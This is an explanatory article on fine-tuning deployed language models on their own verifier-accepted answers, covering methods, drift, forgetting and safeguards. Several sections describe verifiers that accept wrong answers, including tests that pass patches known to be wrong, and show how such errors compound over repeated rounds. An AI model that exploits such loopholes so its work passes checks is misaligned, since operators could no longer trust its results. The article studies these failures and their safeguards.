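# Fine-tuning language models on their own verified answers during deployment: drift, forgetting and safeguards

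## What does it mean for a deployed model to train on its own verified answers?

Self-training during deployment means updating a language model, after its release, on its own answers that have passed some check. Suppose a user asks a programming assistant for a function that merges overlapping date ranges. The model writes the function, and it passes every test in the project's test suite. Usually, the user takes the code and the model stays the same. In a self-training loop, the operator trains the model on the request and the passing code before giving it the next task, so that it becomes slightly more likely to write such code in reply to such a request.

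A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects answers, which here is the test suite. An answer that the verifier accepts is called a verified answer, but it may still be wrong. For example, a suite with no test for empty lists will accept a function that crashes only on empty lists.

### How an update works

A language model contains billions of numbers, its weights, which together turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes those numbers. In supervised fine-tuning the trainer takes a question $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and computes a loss:

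$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each term is larger when the model gives a lower probability to one token of the target. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with 0.99 adds 0.01. A gradient step then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the step. The loss has no term for any other question, so any change in the model's French or knowledge of tax law while it trains on date ranges is a side effect.

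In a self-training loop, the targets are usually on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model rather than from people or an older version. Such an answer is already fairly likely under the model, and training on it makes it more likely.

Many loops leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method, the trainer adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and adjusts only the thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the base model, which is the model as it was before any training in deployment.

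Drift is the accumulated change in a model's behaviour away from the base model, for better or worse. A common measure is KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which gives, in nats, how far one distribution over answers, $p$, is from another, $q$. Some researchers use it to predict forgetting. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If the base model gives two solutions equal chances and the updated model gives them 90% and 10%, KL(updated‖base) is 0.37 nats and KL(base‖updated) is 0.51.

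### Why change the weights at all?

A deployed system can also adapt without training. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving if it keeps and reuses what it has learned, whether it stores this in its parameters or in its other components. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to prefer keeping the weights frozen and rewriting the prompt, stored memories and skill files. Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities. This erosion is a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills through training on something new.

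Freezing the weights does not remove the difficulty, though. Chen and colleagues measure both plasticity, which is how much a system improves on the tasks it is currently learning, and stability, which is how little its performance on other tasks suffers. They ran three frozen-weight methods on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and none scored high on both. One method, which rewrites part of the prompt, raised the agent's score by 15.5 percentage points on tool-use tasks where it had to ask the user for missing details. After 50 more tasks in which needless questions counted against it, the agent had lost 13 of those points.

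Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make the case for training in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They argue that putting stored attempts in the prompt may help a frozen model improve its earlier solutions, but doesn't make the model itself better at the problem. They instead kept training an open model on one hard problem at a time, for a few hundred dollars per problem. On a programming contest for graphics processors, this produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

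### Origins

Learning from one's own filtered output is older than its use in language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied a version called expert iteration to the board game Hex. A slow tree search simulated 10,000 games to choose each move, and a fast neural network learned to imitate its choices. The network then guided the search, which found better moves for the network to imitate. In an early test, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one.

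In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the tree search with an answer key. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-J reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

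Zelikman and colleagues also explained the filter in terms of reinforcement learning. Keeping only the right answers amounts to giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and an answer with reward 0 contributes nothing to the gradient. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it never gets right. To address this, they used "rationalization": they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

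Three variants followed in 2023:

- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs a single round. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions per school-maths question, kept the correct ones that used different equations, and raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7%.
- ReST alternates between sampling a large batch of answers and fine-tuning on it several times, each time with a stricter cut-off. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied it to translation, with a learned model of human preferences as the judge. They lowered the learning rate at each step, because language models quickly overfit small datasets, and kept the original human data in the mix so that the model would not diverge.
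- ReST-EM simplifies this to right-or-wrong feedback. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 maths problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem.

These methods all trained the model before release, in a few large rounds over a fixed set of problems. Like Zelikman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round, and they compared this with continuing from the previous round's model. The two approaches did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting transferred much better to a different programming test. Even with restarts, a second round made the model worse at programming, which they attributed to overfitting on the small problem set. A loop that trains after every solved question uses the smallest possible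 batches. Singh and colleagues warned that an older relative of their method, which also updates on small batches, can move a model far from where it began and leave it good at the target task but worse at others.

The other precursor is test-time training, in which a model updates itself on the input it is about to process. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied this to image classifiers. Before classifying a picture, the network trained on rotated copies of it, predicting the angle of each, which required no human labels. The standard version took ten gradient steps and discarded the update after the prediction. An online version took one step per picture and kept it, and did better still on a stream of similarly damaged images. Sun and colleagues suggested that forgetting the original images did no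 harm there and might even help. That reasoning makes sense for a classifier whose inputs have changed permanently, but much less for a general assistant, which may still need any of its old skills.

Later work brought the method to language models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) describes training a separate adapter for each puzzle, and *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) likewise starts every task from the same fine-tuned model. In both, the training examples come with the task, so the model does not have to produce its own.

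Self-training in deployment filters the model's own answers, as expert iteration and its successors do, and updates the model during use, as test-time training does. Moradi, Mudur and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training*, do this question by question. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, has a small model work through 30 tasks a day and trains its adapter every night.

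### How the loops differ

The most important choice is how to check the answers. Unit tests, proof checkers and known results are external to the model, so their errors don't depend on its judgment. A learned scoring model is easier to extend to new subjects but only estimates correctness. Sometimes the only available check is the user's reaction or the model's own judgment. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023), a 540-billion-parameter model trained without an answer key on the answers it reached most consistently, and its score on school maths rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Such answers are called pseudo-labels, because the trainer treats them as correct without knowing the true answers.

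Loops also differ in how often they update the weights. Updating after each question can help the model answer the next one, but each update uses only one example. Updating every few hours or every night draws on more examples and leaves time to test the new version before anyone uses it.

An operator may keep each change to the model, so that each update builds on the last, or carry out a reset, which discards the change and returns to the base model after a problem or a session. Only kept changes can add up to lasting improvement or damage.

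Finally, a loop may ignore rejected answers or learn from them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use every attempt, making the best-scoring ones more likely and the weak ones less likely. On its shopping tasks, Kongsilp's system gives most rejected attempts one retry. If the retry succeeds, it becomes a lesson, and the two attempts form a preference pair that teaches the model to favour the better one.

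| Loop | Who checks | When the weights change | How long the change lasts | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Answer key | After each pass over the questions | One round, then a fresh start from the base model | Second try with the answer as a hint |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Learned scoring model | Several times per batch of samples | Each step builds on the last | No use |
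| Singh and colleagues | Answer key or unit tests | After each large batch of samples | One round, then a fresh start from the base model | No use |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Score from running the code | After every 512 attempts | One problem | Part of every update |
| Kongsilp | True outcome, user's reaction or the model itself, depending on the experiment | Every night | Each night builds on the last | One retry on shopping tasks, except when the true outcome is the judge |

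### Risks and safeguards

The most obvious risk is that the model learns something wrong. A false accept is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and lesson precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. What counts as correct depends on what the verifier checks. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rationalization led to many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. A check of the final answer cannot catch these.

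A model can forget earlier material even if everything it trains on is correct. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on a series of passages and fine-tuned it on the notes for each passage in turn. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, though it did not collapse.

The third risk is narrowing, where the model appears to keep its skills but uses them in fewer ways. Yuan and colleagues saw an early sign of this. On an average training question, their 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 of its 100 sampled solutions right, but those contained only 2.78 distinct lines of reasoning, about half as many as the smaller models produced. Training on them brought no gain. Researchers look for narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that repeats one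 reliable solution may score well at $k=1$ and gain little from further tries. The model's range of skills can also narrow if most of the accepted answers come from one kind of task.

The usual safeguards act at different points in the loop. A stricter acceptance threshold, or a verifier that may abstain, is meant to keep wrong answers out of training, but does not directly limit how far a correct answer moves the model. Low learning rates and caps on the number of steps do that (Kongsilp allows at most 40 steps a night). Small adapters restrict the form that the change can take. A KL penalty, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues include, discourages the model from moving its answers away from those of the base model. Replay mixes earlier or general examples into each update so that the model keeps training on old skills; Kongsilp's system replays the 150 most recent training examples.

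Resets are meant to make damage reversible. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a version for operators who must be able to return to the earlier model exactly and easily. The base weights stay fixed, and the update may not exceed a size chosen before training. A reset helps only if someone notices the damage, so operators use release tests to compare each new version's score with the previous version's on a fixed set of tasks that it never trains on, before users get it.

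## How does one solved question change the weights, and how long does the change last?

VDS-TTT (verifier-driven sample selection for test-time training), a method by Moradi and colleagues, goes through a list of questions without access to the correct answers. It trains an adapter on each question for which it finds a convincing answer.

### One question, step by step

The adapter, written $\Delta$, starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the base model $\theta_0$. Each question $q_i$ then goes through four steps:

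1. The base model writes $N$ answers with their reasoning. Moradi and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16, with some randomness in the sampling so that the answers differ.
2. A learned verifier scores each answer. Theirs was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates mathematical reasoning.
3. The procedure picks the answer with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold $\tau$, it skips the question. The threshold was 0.99 for GSM8K (school maths) and Math-500 (500 competition problems). For problems from AIME, a harder American competition, it was 0.9, because 0.99 would have ruled out most of them.
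4. Otherwise, the trainer takes $M$ gradient steps on the adapter, $\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \eta \nabla L(\Delta)$, with the chosen answer $r_i$ as the target:

$$L(\Delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log p_{\theta_0+\Delta}(r_{i,t} \mid q_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,t-1})$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that only the adapter's weights change. The score determines whether the trainer uses an answer but does not scale the update, so scores of 0.991 and 0.999 have the same effect. The updated adapter then carries over to the next question. Moradi and colleagues do not report $M$ or the learning rate $\eta$.

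Here is an example with invented numbers. The model samples four answers to the question "How many diagonals does a ten-sided polygon have?": 35, 45, 35 and 70. The verifier scores them 0.97, 0.41, 0.995 and 0.12. The third answer has the highest score and passes the threshold, so it becomes the target.

Suppose this solution is 105 tokens long. The model gave 100 of them a probability of 0.99, because they are routine wording or arithmetic. It gave the other five a probability of 0.5, because the solution could have gone another way there, for instance by counting each diagonal twice. The loss is $100 \times 0.010 + 5 \times 0.693 = 4.47$, and the five uncertain tokens account for 78% of it. They also account for most of the gradient, because the slope of each term with respect to the model's raw score for the target token is $p - 1$, which is −0.5 for an uncertain token and −0.01 for a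 routine one.

If the gradient steps raise the probability of each of the five tokens from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, the loss falls to 3.56. The model's chance of writing this exact solution, $e^{-L}$, rises from 1.1% to 2.8%. Other solutions that contain the same choices also become more likely, perhaps including solutions to other polygon questions.

The calculation would have been the same if the verifier had given 0.995 to the wrong answer, 45. If the best score had been 0.985, the weights would not have changed.

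### What training adds to selection

A system can use a verifier to improve results without any training by returning the highest-scoring of its $N$ answers. Moradi and colleagues measured this too, so the effect of selection can be separated from that of training. On Math-500, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 20.8%.

| Answers per question | Selection alone | With training | Gain from training |
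|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 28.0% | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 26.8% | 30.6% | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 33.6% | 36.6% | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 0.4 points |

With two answers per question, training provided more than half of the total improvement. With 16 answers, selection provided 16.0 points and training added 0.4, which is two questions out of 500. A likely reason is that training reinforces answers the model already gives some of the time, and with 16 attempts the verifier has already found most of them.

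The gain does not always shrink with more answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it grew from 0.8 to 2.5 points on GSM8K as the number of answers rose from two to 16. On AIME problems it fell from 6.7 points, but training still added 4.7 with 16 answers. Moradi and colleagues give no error bars, though they report that repeated runs gave similar results.

They also do not explain how the trained model produced its scored answers. If the model answered each question once, training gave a single answer the benefit of 16 samples and a verifier, so later use would need much less computation. If the verifier again chose among several answers, training added only the last 0.4 points. For the 500 questions, the full procedure took 1.5 hours with two answers per question (about 11 seconds per question) and 4.5 hours with 16 (about 32 seconds per question).

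The scored questions appear to be the ones the model trained on, since the algorithm trains on the test questions and Moradi and colleagues describe no separate set. The model never sees the correct answers, so this is not cheating in the usual sense. But the scores do not measure how much training on today's questions helps with tomorrow's, which is what an operator who keeps an update needs to know. A model that had only memorised the selected answers would match selection on those questions and have no advantage on the skipped ones. The trained model beat selection, which suggests that it learned something more general, unless the verifier also chose the final answers.

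Moradi and colleagues say that freezing the original weights avoids catastrophic forgetting, but they report no test of skills outside mathematics. While the adapter is in place, users interact with the original weights and the adapter together, and that combination can still lose skills. The adapter was also not always small. Its rank was 128 in most runs, which means about a million trainable numbers for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 6% of the full matrix.

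### One pass and repeated passes

In the published algorithm, the frozen base model generates all the candidate answers. A wrong lesson from question 12 can damage the adapter, but it doesn't change the candidates for question 13. Within one pass, changes to the adapter therefore can neither worsen nor improve later training answers.

Moradi and colleagues also ran a repeated version, in which each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that mistake becomes more likely in the next round, when the verifier may accept it again. In their test, accuracy still rose from 81.1% after one round to a peak of 85.4%, then levelled off with small fluctuations. Some rounds beat the score that a perfect verifier would have reached by choosing among the original model's answers, because a trained model can solve questions on which all of its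 original attempts were wrong.

Their stopping rule is harder to use in deployment. The loop ends when accuracy has changed by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ in two successive rounds, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which the method is designed not to need. The rule also detects only plateaus, so with $\epsilon$ at one point, a model that lost two points every round would keep training until it reached the maximum.

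### Training for a single problem

Some loops train a model on one problem and don't use the weights again, so it does not matter if the model becomes worse at everything else. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al.), for example, is designed to find one excellent solution, such as a very fast program or a tighter mathematical bound.

At each step, the open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, and a program scores them. The trainer then takes one gradient step on a rank-32 adapter. A run has 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs about $500.

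Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward. That is a poor fit here, because a model that fails 999 times and then sets a record has succeeded. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead use an objective that favours the best attempts:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta(s) R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the earlier solution an attempt starts from, $a$ is the attempt, $R$ is its score, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. In the gradient, each attempt's weight is $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over attempts from the same $s$, minus 1. A positive weight makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one less likely.

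Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The average-reward objective weights them −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The objective with $\beta = 4$ weights them −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and 2.10, so the model moves towards the best attempt and away from all the others. A very large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves little signal later, when improvements are tiny. The method therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution, using a limit on KL divergence that is separate from its KL penalty.

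The other main component is a search that reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It prefers solutions that have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the components one at a time on the graphics-processor contest mentioned earlier, where the best human program took 1,371 microseconds:

| Version | Best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
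| Training with the new objective, and reuse | 1,203 |
| Training on average reward, and reuse | 1,986 |
| Reuse without training | 2,061 |
| Training with the new objective, without reuse | 5,274 |
| 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen model | 5,352 |

Training did almost nothing without reuse. With reuse, average-reward training helped only slightly and still lost to the best human, while training with the new objective won. These are single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

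The method set several records as of January 2026. For Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question about splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves, it lowered the best upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also improved the bound in an autocorrelation inequality from 1.50314 to 1.50287, and its programs would have won two past AtCoder programming contests. On a second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, it reached 0.959 against the record of 0.961. It matched the best known results for packing circles into a square and did not beat the best human in another graphics-processor contest. On a benchmark for removing noise from gene-activity data, it scored 0.71, against 0.64 for the best existing method. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed that result, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

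All of these problems have graded scores, so one failed attempt can still score higher than another. Many other problems, such as writing a valid proof, are scored only as pass or fail. If all 512 attempts score 0, every weight in the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Two solutions are to train on easier versions of the problem and to learn from the checker's feedback on failed attempts.

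#### Easier variants

AlphaProof trains on easier versions of the problem it is trying to solve. It combines a language model with a search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how the system kept training during that year's contest. After people translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof generated variations on a problem, searched for proofs of them, and trained its language model on every proof that Lean accepted, until it could prove the original.

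Rute (2024) relayed examples of variants from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. AlphaProof might try a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. At this stage, it trains only on the problem and its variants, instead of the 80 million general problems used earlier (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

AlphaProof solved three of the six contest problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours. The announcement gives no result for AlphaProof without the extra training, so it does not show how much the training contributed. It also does not say whether the team kept the specialised weights. The extra training is optional, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter version of AlphaProof on other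 problems with search alone.

#### Learning from failures

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, learn from the text that comes back with a failure. A programming environment might report a division by zero on line 73, together with the input that caused it. Their method for single questions, Test-Time Self-Distillation, has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer $y$ to the question $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$.
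2. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes over the answer it has already written and gives a new probability for each possible token at each position.
3. The trainer updates the model without the feedback so that its probabilities move towards those of the model with the feedback.
4. The updated model tries the question again.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

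where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and the second distribution stays fixed during the gradient step. Suppose a user asks for the numbers up to $n$, the model writes code that includes $n$, and the feedback is that it should not. The model might have given the token that adds 1 to the end of the range a probability of 0.9, but give it only 0.1 after reading the feedback. The signal for that token is $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$, while for most of the code it is close to zero. A pass/fail reward would treat all the tokens alike.

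Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming questions that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, almost never solved. On nine very hard questions, the base model had less than a 3% chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. With 2,750 attempts per question, the training method found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the frozen model and 35.6% for a frozen model with the earlier feedback in its prompt. The training method also solved one question that neither alternative did, after 321 attempts.

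The sample is small and includes only questions that at least one of the three methods had solved. Still, the result shows that training can start before the first success. Including the feedback once in the original model's prompt was not enough, because accuracy was still below 1% on almost all the questions and zero on 78% of them.

Feedback does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied self-distillation to programs for graphics processors, with and without feedback from running the code. The average score over three runs was 26.3% with feedback and 30.4% without. The standard deviations were large, about 8 points, but the version without feedback scored higher in all three runs. The proposed explanation is that these tasks already have detailed numerical scores, so the model's reading of the feedback adds little.

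### What a reset prevents and what it costs

Resetting the weights is simplest when each question has its own update. *TT-SI* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses per-question updates for agents that must choose the right software tool and fill in its inputs. The system first checks how sure the model is by comparing the probabilities of its two most likely actions. If the gap is below 0.95, the model writes a similar question with an answer, trains an adapter on that one example, and answers the real question. The system then restores the original weights. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 60.1%.

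The invented example may have a wrong answer. Acikgoz and colleagues check that the tool call is complete and valid, and choose the tool that most samples agree on, but neither step proves that the answer is right. Resetting the weights after each question limits the harm from a bad example to that question.

Resetting the weights limits drift in the same way. If question $i$ produces the weight change $\Delta_i$, a system with resets answers question $n$ with the weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_n$, while a system that keeps its changes uses $\theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n$. Suppose every change has length $d$. With resets, the model is never further than $d$ from the base model. Without them, after 10,000 questions, it could be $10{,}000d$ away if all the changes point the same way, or around $100d$ away if their directions are random. Distance in weights is only a rough guide to changes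 in behaviour, but resets prevent weight changes from accumulating, regardless of the verifier's quality.

A system that resets its weights after each question doesn't retain what it learned, so it makes the same mistake on later similar questions unless it trains again each time. In the experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues on SealTool, one of the four benchmarks, the system trained 190 separate adapters for 294 questions.

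*ThetaEvolve*, which resembles TTT-Discover, enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to improve the best known bounds on open mathematical problems. Models trained this way also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on, which is evidence that resetting the weights after the first problem can discard useful learning.

An operator can keep some of the benefit by saving the accepted answers and retraining from the base model on the whole collection, as Singh and colleagues did in each round. This prevents changes to the weights from building up across rounds, but any wrong answers in the collection remain, and each retraining takes longer as the collection grows. Kongsilp's nightly updates instead build on the previous night's weights.

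A reset between tasks also does not prevent drift during a task. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this drift in agents that act over many steps. The system updates an adapter every five steps on text from the current episode: the agent's latest message, the latest observation from the environment, or a short summary of progress. It discards the adapter when the episode ends. No verifier checks this text, so the system trains itself without the usual filter.

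An agent that gets stuck can repeat an action, train on the repetition, and become more likely to repeat it again. In failed episodes, the KL divergence between the updated model and the base model rose above 2.0 with plain training (Wang and colleagues do not give the direction of the KL divergence). To counter this, they reduced the weight of repeated text in the loss. A token's weight is $\max(0.05, 1/(1+f))$, where $f$ is how often the most common three-token sequence containing it has appeared in earlier updates of the episode. If that sequence has appeared four times, the token gets a weight of 0.2, while new text keeps its full weight. This kept the divergence below 0.5.

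One episode shows the intended effect. The agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin but could carry only one at a time. Without training, it picked up one bar, put it back, picked up the other, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. With training, it carried the first bar to the bin, returned for the second, and finished in 14 steps.

### Do the weights need to change at all?

The summaries in that study can go into the prompt instead of the training data, which allows a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues tried both with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a set of 140 simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded in 49.3% of episodes with the summaries in its prompt and 54.3% with the summaries trained into the adapter. Without any adaptation, it succeeded in 50.7% according to the main results, or 51.4% according to an appendix.

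Part of that five-point difference comes from the treatment of repeated text, since plain training on the summaries reached only 52.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the notes in the prompt had less influence as the record of the episode grew, particularly after 30 steps. If so, a better way of placing or refreshing the notes might narrow the gap.

Three of the other studies include similar comparisons, although the prompt and the training data do not always contain exactly the same information:

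| Study and measure | No adaptation | Information in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: household tasks completed | 50.7% | 49.3% | 54.3% |
| Acikgoz and colleagues: correct tool calls on SealTool | 66.4% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Hübotter and colleagues: very hard questions solved | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues: fastest program, in microseconds (lower is better) | 5,352 | 2,061 | 1,203 |

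Training did better in all four comparisons, but the prompt's contribution varied widely. In the graphics-processor contest, reusing old solutions in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement. In the test by Hübotter and colleagues, the prompt could hold only about 32,000 tokens, so the system discarded the oldest feedback once the prompt was full, typically after about 1,000 attempts on the very hard questions. Training has no such limit, which makes its advantage most plausible on long problems. All four comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a training method, so they had more reason to tune it than the alternative.

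Each adapter was useful for one question, problem or episode, so these results support temporary training. They do not show that an operator should keep the changed weights for the next user.

Temporary training adds overhead because every task in progress needs its own adapter. Wang and colleagues ran 16 episodes at once on a shared base model, with separate processors to train the adapters and swap them in. The 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes, compared with 14.6 without training.

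## What does the filter let through, and how do its mistakes grow?

A self-training loop trains the model on whatever answers its verifier accepts, including any wrong ones. Even verifiers outside the model, such as proof checkers, unit tests, answer keys and separately trained scorers, check something narrower than whether an answer is right.

### What each verifier certifies

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But Lean cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. For example, if a translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, so a worthless proof passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It cites an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and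 statements that nobody could prove. It also cites a system with 84.5% precision that automatically translates answers into Lean before proving them.

Unit tests check a program's output only on the tested inputs. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) checked model-written programs against a second set of about 105 tests per exercise. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the new ones. Tests for larger projects have similar gaps. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

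An answer key can be used to check only the final answer, and the software that compares answers with the key errs mostly by rejecting correct ones. For example, it may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers it accepts are correct, but it rejects 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, it rejects 42–65% of correct answers.

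A trained scorer can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. One language model that Gupta and Joshi discuss accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on Math-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A scoring model in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### How many lessons are correct?

Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Right answers that pass make up $pa$ of all answers, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-p)b$. Lesson precision is therefore

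$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, the same filter gives very different results on easy and hard questions:

| Model's accuracy $p$ | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | Lesson precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 99% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

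The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $a/b$, which here is 18. Odds of 3 to 7 become 54 to 7, so most accepted answers are right. On the hardest questions, where the model has the most to learn, odds of 1 to 19 become only 18 to 19, so the filter accepts slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

The formula also shows that a verifier can reject many right answers and still be useful. At $p = 0.3$, the language model that accepted a third of wrong answers would give a precision of 52%. The scoring model that rejected 39% of right answers would give 93%. (The error rates come from different test sets, so this is only a rough comparison.)

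In practice $a$ and $b$ also depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. As the answering model became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. An operator who measures $a$ and $b$ once, on average questions, will overestimate precision on hard ones.

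#### Why more samples can mean worse lessons

Many systems sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score. A score reflects both the quality of the answer and the scorer's error, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers is likely to be one that the scorer overrated. If all 16 are wrong, the system trains on whichever wrong answer the scorer rated highest.

Sampling more answers per question also produces more lessons from hard questions. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 2% of the time on the other half, with $a$ and $b$ as before. With one answer per question, an easy question produces a lesson 73% of the time and a hard one 7% of the time, and 93% of the lessons are correct. With 16 independent answers per question, almost every easy question produces a lesson, but so do 67% of the hard ones. The share of lessons that are correct falls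 to 70%, even if the right and wrong answers that pass have equally high scores.

Sampling until an answer passes does not avoid this. The chance that a passing answer is right equals the lesson precision for that question, whether it passed on the first attempt or the thousandth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit on accuracy for systems that resample without training, and Chuyifei Zhang notes that no amount of computing power raises it.

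A stricter threshold on hard questions can help if it lowers $b$ more than $a$. Moradi and colleagues instead used a looser threshold for the difficult AIME problems.

### How blind-spot errors can take over

A loop that continues from its own updated model applies the filter again and again. Some wrong answers are blind-spot errors, which the verifier accepts every time. Suppose that a model's answers start out as follows:

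- 50% are right, and the verifier accepts each with a 90% chance.
- 48% are detectable errors, which it never accepts.
- 2% are blind-spot errors, which it always accepts.

Suppose also that training makes the model's next answers match the mix of accepted ones. After $k$ rounds, the ratio of right answers to blind-spot errors is

$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.9^k}{0.02 \times 1^k} = 25 \times 0.9^k$$

This drops below 1 when $k$ exceeds $\ln 25 / \ln(1/0.9) = 30.6$, so the errors overtake the right answers in round 31.

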